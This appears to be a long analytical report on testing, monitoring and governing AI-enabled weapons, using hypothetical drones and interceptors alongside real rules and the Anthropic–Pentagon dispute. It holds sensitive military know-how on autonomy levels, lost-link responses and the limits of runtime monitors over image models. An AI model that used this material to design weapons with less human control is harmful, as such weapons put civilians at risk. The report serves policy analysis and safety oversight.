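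The guarantee holds only if these numbers are correct. If jamming increases the position error to 200 metres, the drone can leave the box even though its monitor is working perfectly. Deactivation must also happen in time, because a diving Sandpiper can no longer pull up below a certain height.

The fallback must also be safe in the situation where the drone uses it. *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons* (Cummings, 2026) describes an accident in San Francisco in late 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise self-driving car. The car braked, struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it moved to the kerb. Moving to the kerb is usually a sensible fallback, but the car had no sensor that could detect a person beneath it.

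### The system that stops fighters hitting the ground

The best evidence that automatic limits can work comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on US Air Force F-16s in 2014. It prevents pilots from flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground, for example after they black out in a hard turn.

The system continually predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Edwards AFB, the California base where the Air Force tested it, the autopilot takes over the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. It rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity until the ground is no longer a danger. The pilot can override it.

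Air Combat Command wants the system to activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. A system that interrupted every low pass would annoy pilots, who might switch it off. Sometimes the system must still act well above the ground. In one incident that Popular Science describes, it took over at about 4,000 feet because the aircraft's speed and path already required immediate action. The pilots in that incident and another woke during the pull-up and helped, but the Air Force Safety Center concluded that they would have been too late without the system.

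The latest public count is at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved. Tal Galaor, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division, gave these figures at a conference, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a 2 December report on Israel's plan to install the system. They may be out of date, because Lockheed Martin's web page *Auto GCAS* gives the same figures alongside text that refers to 2019 as being in the future.

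Deciding what counts as a save also takes judgement. The Safety Center credits the software with saves in three incidents involving another fighter, the F-22, but Lockheed Martin considers only one of them a definite save, according to Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska*.

A count of saves leaves out crashes that the system failed to prevent. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* estimates that the system could prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in accidents of this kind, which make up 75% of all F-16 deaths. If both figures are right, it could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. The estimate comes from an Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system, but the testing was substantial. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours of flight tests before the system entered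 service. The US Navy has also decided to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week.

This is strong evidence for a monitor with a simple fallback, but the system overrules a human pilot rather than a learned function. Its fallback, pulling up, is also almost always safer than hitting a mountain. A weapon may have no equally safe fallback, because a Lapwing that stops firing could let a missile through. AFRL notes that the system relies on satellite positioning and the terrain database, so a false position or a hill missing from the database could defeat it.

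### What a simple monitor cannot check

Auto GCAS works because a computer can measure height, speed and position and compare them with a map. A weapon's monitor can likewise measure where the weapon is, how long it has flown and how many times it has fired, but it cannot measure whether a person is a civilian.

A camera can detect a person's shape, clothing and movements, but legal protection depends on facts that may not be visible. A man carrying a rifle may be a fighter, a farmer guarding sheep or a soldier trying to surrender. A monitor that judged from images whether a person was protected would need its own learned function, which would be as hard to verify as the one it supervised. A second image model might still catch some of the first model's errors, and a detector might flag unfamiliar inputs, but neither could guarantee that the weapon would not attack a civilian.

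Designers can enforce measurable substitutes. For example, the Sandpiper's monitor could block any attack within 300 metres of a clinic on a list. This would reliably protect the listed clinics, but not one that opened in a school last week. The monitor could also reject any object shorter than five metres, which would rule out attacks on motorcycles but not on a tractor with a trailer.

Limits on area, time and number still reduce the harm a wrong identification can do. If each of 20 Lapwing batteries may launch two interceptors before an operator renews its permission, a shared fault can cause up to 40 wrongful launches, but no more before people have a chance to stop it.

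An area limit prevents most harm to civilians in places where few civilians go, such as a patch of open sea closed to shipping. Over farmland, the Sandpiper's area monitor would not stop it from attacking a tractor inside the permitted area, so preventing that attack still depends on the image model. A hazard analysis should therefore not give the model a lower software control category just because the drone has an area monitor.

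### When the radio link fails

If the radio link fails, the crew can no longer veto the weapon's actions or deactivate it. The Department of Defense lists lost communications among the safety concerns for unmanned systems. Designers have to decide beforehand what the weapon will do if that happens.

| Response | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Return | The crew loses the attack, and an armed drone flies back towards its own side, perhaps with poor navigation |
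| Hold and wait for the link | The battery runs down, and the enemy has time to shoot at the drone |
| Neutralise | The crew loses the drone, and the explosion or debris may hurt someone below |
| Continue | The drone attacks although nobody can call it off |

The best response to a lost link can change during a flight. A Sandpiper that loses its link on the way to the search box could return. One that loses it while searching could circle for two minutes, then fly to a recovery point the crew chose on empty ground. The department recommends that operators be able to set such alternative points before or during a mission. An analyst also needs to consider what happens when the link comes back. If an approval arrives three minutes after it was sent, the drone should reject it.

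Continuing an attack after the link fails is easiest to defend when a person approved the target moments before. An approval becomes less reliable with every second, because people move. In an eight-second dive, someone walking at 1.5 metres a second can cover 12 metres, and a car travelling at 15 metres a second can cover 120. If the link fails a full minute before impact, the car can come from 900 metres away, far outside the picture the crew approved.

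The war in Ukraine has made it urgent to decide what a drone should do when it loses contact with its pilot. Both sides jam the radio links of small attack drones. The link is often weakest on the final approach, when the drone is flying low, hills and buildings block its signal, and jammers are close. If a drone returned or neutralised itself whenever it lost contact, the enemy could defeat it with a jammer. Developers have therefore added software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the drone over the last stretch without a signal. Some drones instead trail an optical fibre, which jammers cannot block, so the pilot can still see the video and call off the attack. The fibre adds weight and can snag or break.

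When a drone's software only follows the target its pilot chose, a person has made the selection. The danger is greater if the drone loses that target behind smoke and locks on to the next vehicle it detects, because the software has then selected a target itself. A simple monitor could reduce this risk by making the drone break off when the tracked position jumps further in a tenth of a second than any vehicle could drive, although it would miss a switch between two trucks parked side by side.

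### Leaving the learned function out

A designer can also avoid an image model's errors by leaving the model out. Nagy and Sivapragasam recommended asking whether each function in the Navy's delivery robots needed AI. A Sandpiper without an image model could fly to coordinates the crew supplied. It would never mistake a tractor for a howitzer on its own, but if the howitzer had moved, the drone would hit whatever was now at those coordinates.

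Written rules can also be wrong, as when the Patriot's criteria matched a British Tornado, but engineers can read and correct them. Cummings writes that most AI in weapons still consists of such rules, although developers are working hard to add neural networks.

#### The case for barring generative AI

Generative AI produces new text, images or computer code from patterns in its training data. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former US Navy fighter pilot who ran the Tomahawk experiment with Guerlain, argues in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) that governments should not let generative AI control, direct, guide or govern any weapon. She would keep the ban until researchers can predict when these models will hallucinate, or make things up, and until developers have access to real-world test sites.

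Cummings's argument starts from the uncertainty of war. Drones can already keep their balance and follow stored rules, but an attack may require judgement about facts that nobody can confirm. In 1991, for example, the United States bombed an Iraqi plant with a sign in English calling it a baby milk factory. US officials said the sign was a ruse and the plant made biological weapons, and people still dispute whether it was a legitimate target. Cummings argues that a model that invents facts would add to such uncertainty. She does not think human supervision would solve the problem, because weapons move too fast and a stream of false information would overload the operators.

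Some of her evidence is out of date. She cites tests in which GPT-4, released in 2023, planned successfully in about 12% of attempts, and others in which it struggled with mathematics. Newer models are far better at both, so an argument based on those scores would no longer hold. She also writes that neural networks give different outputs each time they receive the same input. Engineers can usually prevent this, but consistent outputs don't make a model safer if it labels the same tractor as a howitzer every time.

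The argument's stronger point is that a model that is rarely wrong is still hard to use safely if nobody can tell when it will be wrong. But that objection also applies to the Sandpiper's image model. Cummings herself reports that self-driving cars brake for obstacles that do not exist, and that researchers do not agree on why. Her 2026 paper attributes half of the cars' crashes in the California data to possible false detections, because other drivers hit the cars from behind. Human drivers are hit from behind in about 30% of their crashes, so false detections probably explain fewer than half of the self-driving cars' crashes.

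Yet in the 2026 paper, Cummings opposes an outright ban on AI in weapons and calls for rigorous testing and governance, because the same AI is also used in home devices and commercial aircraft. This objection is unconvincing, because a government can forbid one use of a technology and allow the rest. OpenAI did something similar when it cut off a person who had connected ChatGPT to a voice-controlled gun. Cummings does, however, call generative AI "highly unsuitable" for weapons.

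#### Replies to the proposed ban

One reply is that generative AI might protect civilians. In *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, written before Cummings's papers, Boulanin (2025) suggests that a model trained on pictures and text could interpret a whole scene. It might work out why people are running towards an object, or help a weapon distinguish fighters from civilians and the wounded. Boulanin also warns that such a model could miss a surrender, or misread a commander's order and send a weapon into forbidden territory. A position monitor could stop the weapon at the border, but no simple monitor could detect that the model had missed a surrender.

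A designer might keep some of the generative model's benefit by letting it block attacks but never start them. If the model falsely reported a civilian beside a howitzer, the Sandpiper would lose a chance to attack. If it missed a real civilian, the crew would be no worse off than without it, provided they had not relaxed their own checks. This would work less well for the Lapwing, because a false report of an airliner could stop it from intercepting a missile. Cummings's proposal would forbid both uses, since she opposes letting generative models influence weapon control at all. That seems too strict for a model that could only prevent a Sandpiper attack, although someone would have to test whether crews came to rely on it.

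Cummings anticipates the objection that a ban would slow development. She accepts that neural networks cannot mature in simulation alone, and points out that the scale of false braking became clear only after self-driving cars reached real roads. She proposes building physical test ranges and funding research on predicting hallucinations. Ranges would let developers find failures without experimenting on people in a war, but they could not reproduce every trick an enemy might try.

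Others doubt that states would accept a ban. In slides from 2024, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons are already too numerous and useful to ban, and that the weapons that states do ban tend to be both inhumane and not very effective. This is a serious objection to a general ban on autonomous weapons, but a weaker one to Cummings's narrower proposal, because a ban on generative control would leave most weapons now in service unaffected.

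It would be difficult to define what such a ban covers. In a statement from the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf calls the distinction between decision-support systems and autonomous weapons superficial in practice. If a generative model recommended targets and an officer approved each one in 20 seconds, a ban limited to the weapon's own controls would not cover the model. Cummings's ban would, because she considers generative AI unready for weapons even as an assistive tool. Governments adopting her ban would still have to decide whether it covered a program that only summarised intelligence reports for an officer to read before choosing a target.

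## Testing a learned function before use and monitoring it in use

A team that keeps a learned function in a weapon needs to know how often that function fails. Tests before the weapon enters service give a first estimate. Monitoring then shows whether the estimate still holds when the season, the enemy's tactics or the software changes.

### How many trials a failure rate requires

Suppose the Sandpiper's developers want to show that its image model rarely mistakes a tractor for a howitzer. They show it n tractors and it makes no mistakes. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

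(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 300 clean trials, the developers can claim a failure rate just under 1%. To claim less than 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000. Any failure along the way raises the number:

| Failures seen | Upper bound | Trials to show under 1% | Trials to show under 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300 | 30,000 |
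| 1 | 4.7/n | 470 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630 | 63,000 |

Good models often fail such a test. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, gets through 300 trials without a mistake only 22% of the time. This tempts developers to retrain the model and retest it until it passes. If they test ten models that each have a true failure rate of 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass by luck. A reviewer should therefore ask how many attempts came before the successful one.

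The developers also have to decide what counts as a trial. If a Sandpiper examines 200 objects on each flight and mislabels 1 in 10,000, about 2% of flights will include a wrong label. The developers would need about six million error-free trials on single objects to show that fewer than 1 in 10,000 flights will include a wrong label.

Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, give a similar example from visual inspection. A model that is right about 95% of image patches checks items with as many as 30 patches. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a 30-patch item is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 78.5%. Their conclusion that every use of the system should be expected to go wrong is an exaggeration, because about one in five of these items would have no errors, and the share would be higher if the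 errors clustered on a few difficult items.

### Why trials in the wrong conditions prove less

Training fits a very flexible curve to a set of examples. As Stadelmann and colleagues explain, the curve follows reality closely where examples are plentiful but can swing widely where they are scarce. The model produces an output in both cases, with nothing to show that it is a guess where examples are scarce. Developers usually measure accuracy on a held-back part of the original data, so the result applies in the field only if conditions there resemble those in the data.

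Suppose the 300 clean trials all took place on dry ground, but 10% of the tractors a Sandpiper meets will be standing in snow. The overall failure rate is

0.9 × (rate on dry ground) + 0.1 × (rate in snow)

The trials show that the first rate is under 1% but don't measure the second. On the test evidence alone, the overall rate could be as high as 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%, or 10.9%. A million more trials on dry ground would not bring that upper limit below 10%. Engineers may have good reasons to expect the model to cope with snow, but the trials have not tested that judgement.

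If the 300 pictures show only 30 different tractors, with ten pictures of each, they may provide little more evidence than 30 trials would. The bound is then close to 10%.

The number of trials needed to test every combination of conditions grows quickly. Five kinds of ground, four kinds of weather, four times of day and three kinds of camouflage make 240 combinations, and 300 trials of each would total 72,000. Combinatorial testing covers interactions between conditions with fewer trials. Here, as few as 20 well-chosen cases include every pair of conditions. They could reveal that the model fails at dusk in snow, but they cannot establish a failure rate, and they may miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions combine.

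Random trials are also a poor measure of how the model will perform against an enemy who is trying to fool it. Someone building decoys will look for a rare object that the model gets wrong and then make hundreds of copies.

### American and British test rules

The binding American rules are in the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for tests under realistic conditions. Its main protection against misleading results is an independent set of test data. The set must share no examples with the development data, and testers must not show it to the developers. It must contain both familiar and unfamiliar examples, and testers should add to it over time.

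The manual also requires tests of the model inside the complete weapon. Developers often compress a model to fit a small onboard computer, and the compressed version may behave differently. Testers must also try to deceive the model or poison its data.

The manual sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum number of trials. That is reasonable, because a Lapwing over open sea and a Sandpiper over farmland need different standards, but it also lets a hurried program run 300 trials where 30,000 would be appropriate. The manual does not cover generative AI or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. The department plans to add them when test procedures mature. Until then, the manual has no test procedure for a generative model in a weapon, which gives some support to Cummings's proposed ban.

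Two guidebooks cover developmental testing, in which engineers look for faults while the design can still change. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) says that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Test teams struggle to generalise from any one test because the components' outputs are hard to predict, small changes in the input can alter those outputs, and developers revise the components quickly. The guidebook recommends involving testers from the start and using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about what software can do.

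The second is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025). It points out that removing the operator shifts responsibility for safety to the designer, developer and tester. Its methods include STPA, runtime assurance and further testing after the armed forces have accepted a system. It excludes decision aids that do not physically act, so it would not cover the headquarters program that rates areas free of civilians, though the February guidebook could. Neither guidebook binds a program as the manual does.

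Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. Like the American manual, it covers a system's whole life, including its time in service.

### The cuts at the Pentagon's test office

Rules of this kind depend on people with the time and knowledge to challenge a program's test plan. In the United States, the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress created in 1983, does much of that work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered sharp cuts to its staff.

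Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the office went from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, citing figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the number of posts had risen to 45 by January 2026. The number of programs the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, so there were about two programs for each authorised post before the order and nearly four in January 2026.

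The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the decision would remove redundancy and give the armed services greater trust, according to DefenseScoop. The services still run their own operational tests. But a service that badly wants a weapon is less likely to insist on an awkward test than an office that reports separately to Congress is.

Remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. Breaking Defense also reports gaps in expertise in electronic warfare, the use of radio signals to jam or deceive. This is mostly testimony from people whose colleagues had lost their jobs. It is good evidence that the office can do less, but does not show how many faults it has missed.

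Many AI-enabled weapons may never reach the office. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that in February 2026 the office's list included only 15 of about 110 programs on a fast-track route to service. Staff worried that the services could use this route to avoid some tests.

Outsiders can also see less than before. By 31 July 2026 the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website, according to a letter from two members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). The members ask Hegseth to restore the reports and reverse the cuts. They mention the fall to 30 posts but not the later rise to 45. They also complain that the Pentagon had not acted on any of 13 recommendations about test policy that GAO made in December 2025. The Pentagon had fully agreed with seven of them, according to GAO.

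A different Pentagon office oversees the responsible use of AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reports that the office had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. By then, the department had reported 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), and had adopted a strategy that put speed first.

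### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Tests cannot include everything a weapon will encounter. A Sandpiper may fly over a type of harvester that its developers never photographed. The image model will still label the harvester, so designers can add a detector that checks whether an object resembles the training data.

One kind of detector takes the list of numbers the model calculates from each picture and measures how far it is from the lists for the training pictures. Another runs several separately trained models and treats disagreement among them as a warning. Stadelmann and colleagues caution that methods for measuring a model's uncertainty often need a lot of computing power and expertise, and that many commercial systems lack these methods.

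The designer has to choose how unusual an object must be to raise an alarm. Suppose a Sandpiper examines 1,000 objects, 20 of which are of an unfamiliar kind. With invented but plausible detection rates, three settings might perform like this:

| Setting | Unfamiliar objects caught | Unfamiliar objects missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: flags 95% of unfamiliar and 20% of familiar objects | 19 | 1 | 196 | 9% |
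| Medium: 80% and 5% | 16 | 4 | 49 | 25% |
| Relaxed: 50% and 1% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50% |

If an alarm only stops the Sandpiper from attacking, the sensitive setting is attractive, since a false alarm means a missed howitzer at worst. If an alarm blocked the Lapwing's launch, the same setting would stop it from firing at one in five familiar missiles and leave the airbase exposed, so the Lapwing should pass the track to its operator instead. But an operator who sees ten false alarms for every real one may soon ignore them all.

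A good score in a published study can also mislead a buyer. Detectors are generally much better at flagging objects that differ wildly from the training data than objects that differ slightly. A detector might easily flag a camel but miss a new tractor with its front loader raised like a gun barrel, and the tractor is far more likely to draw an attack. A buyer should ask for results on images of close lookalikes taken with the weapon's own camera, with missed detections and false alarms reported separately.

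No detector of this kind catches errors on familiar objects, such as mislabeling a common tractor in ordinary light, because nothing about the picture is unusual.

### Tracking drift

Drift is a gradual change that makes a model's training data out of date. For example, leaves fall, farmers buy new machines, or the enemy starts covering its howitzers with nets. The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to enable "timely detection of data drift".

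The simplest check compares the model's recent outputs with those from its tests. Suppose the Sandpiper's model labelled 2% of objects as howitzers in testing, and in one week of flights it labels 50 of 1,000 objects that way. The expected number is 20, with a standard deviation of about 4.4, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the count cannot show whether more howitzers have arrived or the model has begun to mislabel tractors. To find out, somebody has to check a sample of the labels against better evidence.

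Analysts who check a small sample can easily miss a change in the error rate. If 2% of nominations are wrong and analysts check 50 a month, they will find no errors in 36% of months. If the error rate doubles to 4%, they will still find none in 13% of months. A force that uses few weapons may therefore take a long time to notice that a model's error rate has doubled.

The Sandpiper without a radio link is even worse, because it sends nothing back. Its owners would learn about its mistakes only from what other drones, soldiers or villagers happened to see.

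### Logs and incident reports

After an accident, investigators need to reconstruct what the machine computed and what the people saw. They could do this for the Vincennes using the ship's recordings, but the two accounts of the Navy F/A-18 accident still conflict.

A useful log for the Sandpiper would contain, for each decision:

- the exact version of the model and of the target profile
- the picture, the label and the score
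- the drone's position estimate, operating mode and radio status
- any alarm, and anything a runtime monitor blocked
- what the crew's screen showed and what the crew did, with all times taken from one clock.

The drone destroys its own memory when it explodes, so it has to transmit the most important data before impact. The analyst should also rate the Sandpiper's video recorder again if commanders start to use its video to decide whether the model is safe. The recorder had a software criticality index of 5 because it was used only to train crews, but with this new use, a corrupted file could keep a dangerous weapon in service.

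Logs are of little use unless someone reports the events worth examining, including near misses, such as a crew cancelling a dive after noticing that the supposed howitzer was a tractor. Drones that use the same model share its weaknesses, so a report from one unit should reach all the others, not just the developer. The Army's training did not warn Patriot crews about the system's errors, although tests had already revealed them.

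A report also needs to state how many times the function was used, because three errors in 100 flights is a much higher error rate than three in 10,000. If a commander punishes every crew that reports a near miss, crews will soon stop reporting them, and the record will look excellent even if near misses continue.

### Why retraining undoes earlier evidence

Retraining a model may change millions of its internal numbers at once. The new version may recognise the harvester that confused the old one, but it may also mislabel a bus that the old one got right. The 30,000 clean trials are evidence about the old model. Even retraining on the same data can produce a different model, and the manual instructs testers to take this into account.

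Testers can recover some of the earlier evidence by running both versions on the same pictures. The new model can be wrong only where the old model was also wrong or where the two disagree. So

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

Suppose the upper bound on the old model's failure rate was 0.01%, and the two versions agree on all 3,000 fresh pictures that represent the conditions of use. By the 3/n rule, the rate of disagreement is below 0.1%, so the new model's failure rate is below 0.11%. Because this combines two 95% bounds, the confidence is only about 90%. Testers don't have to label the pictures on which the versions agree. In practice, a worthwhile retraining will change some answers, and testers can concentrate on those.

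In 2021, Nagy and Miller advised against updating training data on deployed platforms and said that the Navy's safety reviewers should re-examine any update. But they expected that the reviewers would fall behind as machine learning spread. Other parts of the Navy, meanwhile, were trying to send software patches to ships in hours instead of weeks. Nagy and Miller called for new procedures and suggested delivering large training files on secured storage devices instead of over unreliable radio links.

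Their example of a ship that mistakes a damaged download for a good one is the weaker part of their argument, because a weapon can be built to reject any file without a valid digital signature. This check also guards against tampering. But a valid signature shows only that the file is the one somebody approved, so it offers no protection if that person approved an untested model.

The argument for faster updates has grown stronger since 2021. In a war with heavy jamming, an enemy can change its frequencies, decoys and camouflage much faster than a test team can run 30,000 trials. Without updates, a model also becomes less safe as conditions diverge from those it was trained on, so refusing all updates is not always the cautious choice.

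A team can ease the conflict by sorting updates by what they could make the weapon do. A new list of radio frequencies should not affect which objects the Sandpiper attacks, if the radio software is properly separated from the rest. An addition to the list of protected clinics can only prevent attacks. The team could release both updates within hours, after a brief check. A retrained image model could cause attacks on new kinds of objects, so it needs a full retest.

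If commanders cannot wait for that, the new model can first run in the background while the old one controls the drone, and the system can record every disagreement between them. A few units can then use the new model with human approval and a smaller search box before the rest receive it.

### When to withdraw, retest or tighten limits

The manual requires the program manager to set criteria that will trigger new tests after a weapon enters service, but does not list them. A team should write them down before the first use, because a commander in the middle of a campaign will find reasons to keep a useful weapon. For the Sandpiper, they might be:

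| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The drone attacks, or nearly attacks, the wrong object and nobody can explain why | Withdraw every drone with that version of the model |
| A unit cannot show which version it is using, or its logs are missing | Withdraw that unit's drones until it can |
| Developers retrain or compress the model, or fit a new camera | Retest before use |
| The drone moves to a region or season that the tests did not cover | Require human approval and shrink the search box while testers collect local pictures |
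| Alarms about unfamiliar objects become much more frequent than in testing | Do the same, and check a sample of labels |
| The enemy introduces a new decoy or form of camouflage | Remove the affected target type from the profile, then retest |

Withdrawing the Lapwing could expose the airbase to missiles, so the first response there should usually be to prohibit automatic mode. The manual also mentions returning to an earlier version of the software, which is quick, but developers presumably replaced that version for a reason, and an enemy may already know how to fool it.

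The team should also decide how many errors are too many. If the failure rate really is 1 in 10,000, as the developers claimed, the chance of any failure in the first 500 uses is only about 5%. A single wrongful attack that early is therefore strong evidence against the claim, and the army should not wait for a second one to confirm it.

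## Rules and approvals: armed forces, suppliers and international talks

A development team can write down when it would withdraw a weapon, but in the United States and Britain, senior officials and military lawyers decide whether the weapon may enter service. The companies that supply AI models have also tried to set conditions, and states have spent more than a decade discussing common rules in Geneva.

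### Senior review in the United States

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense last reissued in January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A panel of senior officials must also review some weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. The directive does not forbid any kind of autonomous weapon.

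The panel checks, among other things, that the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, will stop or ask an operator before continuing. Whether a weapon goes to the panel depends mainly on who selects the target. Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, are exempt. Weapons that defend a staffed base or ship against sudden or massed attack are also exempt if an operator supervises them and they aim at objects, not people.

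| Weapon | Probable classification | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| Sandpiper that needs approval | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Sandpiper with a five-second veto | Autonomous, with a supervising operator | Yes |
| Sandpiper without a radio link | Autonomous | Yes |
| Lapwing in automatic mode | Autonomous, with a supervising operator, for local defence | No |

The exemption for local defence is understandable, because armed forces have used such weapons for decades and an incoming missile leaves little time to respond. But it covers the same kind of weapon as Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption for the version of the Sandpiper that needs the crew's approval assumes that the crew selects the target. If the crew sees only a blurry picture and the model's label, the software has done most of the selecting, yet the weapon still does not go before the panel.

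The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The United States told other governments in 2018 that the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, and even between functions of one weapon. It also said that human judgement does not require manual control, because a commander exercises judgement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. Sari (2026) points out that the directive defines an operator as a person, so a human must make any assessment it reserves to the operator. But the directive sets no minimum time for that assessment and no minimum share of errors that the operator must catch. One panel could approve the Sandpiper without a radio link because its search box is small, another could reject it, and both could be reading the rule correctly.

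The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. Waivers are most likely for rushed programs, which are also likely to have had the least testing. The department does not publish its reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how many weapons the senior review panel has rejected. Congress requires yearly reports on approvals and deployments through 2029.

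Sari (2026) still cites the 2023 edition, but the panel depends on test evidence, and the Pentagon's test office has since lost most of its staff. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) argues that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means, and that the definitions need an update.

### Legal review and the duty to verify a target

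Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States is not a member, but its own policy requires legal reviews.

The hard question for the Sandpiper is whether the image model may verify the target. The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that what they attack is a military objective. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* presents evidence that this duty concerns the specific object, not just its category. Red Cross draft rules from 1958 required objectives to belong to a category of recognised military importance and to be "duly identified". Norway's military manual requires attackers to locate "the right person" in a planned attack. An appeals chamber in Radovan Karadžić's case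 asked what the attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific object.

When a person selects the target in advance, that person can complete the whole duty before launch. The crew of a Sandpiper without a radio link chooses only the category, howitzers, and the model selects each specific object. A lawyer reviewing this weapon therefore needs its error rates for the terrain and season in which the crew will use it. "90% accurate" would not be enough, as the rocket-launcher example showed.

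What is feasible also depends on the situation. The Lapwing's operator may have only seconds to check a track, while the Sandpiper's crew could often wait for a second drone. The same model error rate might therefore be acceptable for one weapon but not the other.

### Britain's rules

Britain is a party to the protocol, so it must review new weapons. Its 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That can mean live supervision or limits set beforehand, so Britain, like the United States, could in principle accept a weapon that nobody can call off.

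JSP 936, the 2024 directive on dependable AI, turns the policy's five principles into duties for each project. The principles are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and refer the more serious ones upwards for approval.

The British directive, JSP 936, applies to AI, while the American Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons. The headquarters program that rates areas as free of civilians is AI but not a weapon, so only JSP 936 covers it. A weapon that attacks whatever matches its hand-written rules, as a British Tornado once did, falls under Directive 3000.09 but might not count as AI, so JSP 936 might not cover it. A force that wants to cover every critical function needs both kinds of rule.

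Britain is also changing what its lawyers have to review. In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the government promised to connect sensors, decision-makers and weapons across the armed forces in a "digital targeting web" by 2027. The parts of this network that find, choose and attack a target may differ from one attack to the next, so it is not obvious which combination a lawyer should review.

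### Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon

In 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon insisted on the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets with no human involved. He accepted that such weapons might eventually be necessary for national defence and offered to help with research. Pentagon officials said that they had no plans for the uses Anthropic feared, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out.

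On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Defense Secretary Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company sued, and the first court rulings were split.

The Pentagon had a fair point about who should make military policy, since voters can remove a government but not a supplier. But existing rules did not give Anthropic what it wanted. A fully autonomous weapon that passes the senior review, or gets a waiver, is lawful under American policy, so "any lawful purpose" would include it.

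OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the same day and published part of the wording. The agreement allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would keep its own safety filters, involve its own security-cleared staff, and run the models only in the cloud rather than on devices such as drones.

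The clause on weapons applies only where another rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 instead requires appropriate human judgment, which a commander can exercise before launch. If the panel approved a Sandpiper without a radio link, the clause might therefore not apply to it. Running the model only in the cloud is a firmer restriction because it depends less on how lawyers interpret a phrase.

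### What a supplier can enforce

A contract can give the supplier a right to object, but the supplier can use it only for uses it knows about, and military operations are mostly secret. If the supplier does object, the customer can switch to another supplier. The Pentagon, for example, had a new agreement within hours of breaking with Anthropic.

Hosting the model gives the supplier more power, because it can see requests and refuse service, as OpenAI did when it cut off the person with the voice-controlled gun. Hosting also keeps the model out of weapons that cannot rely on a radio link. If a Sandpiper had to send each picture to a data centre and wait two seconds for a reply, a car travelling at 15 metres a second would move 30 metres in that time, and a jammer could block the reply.

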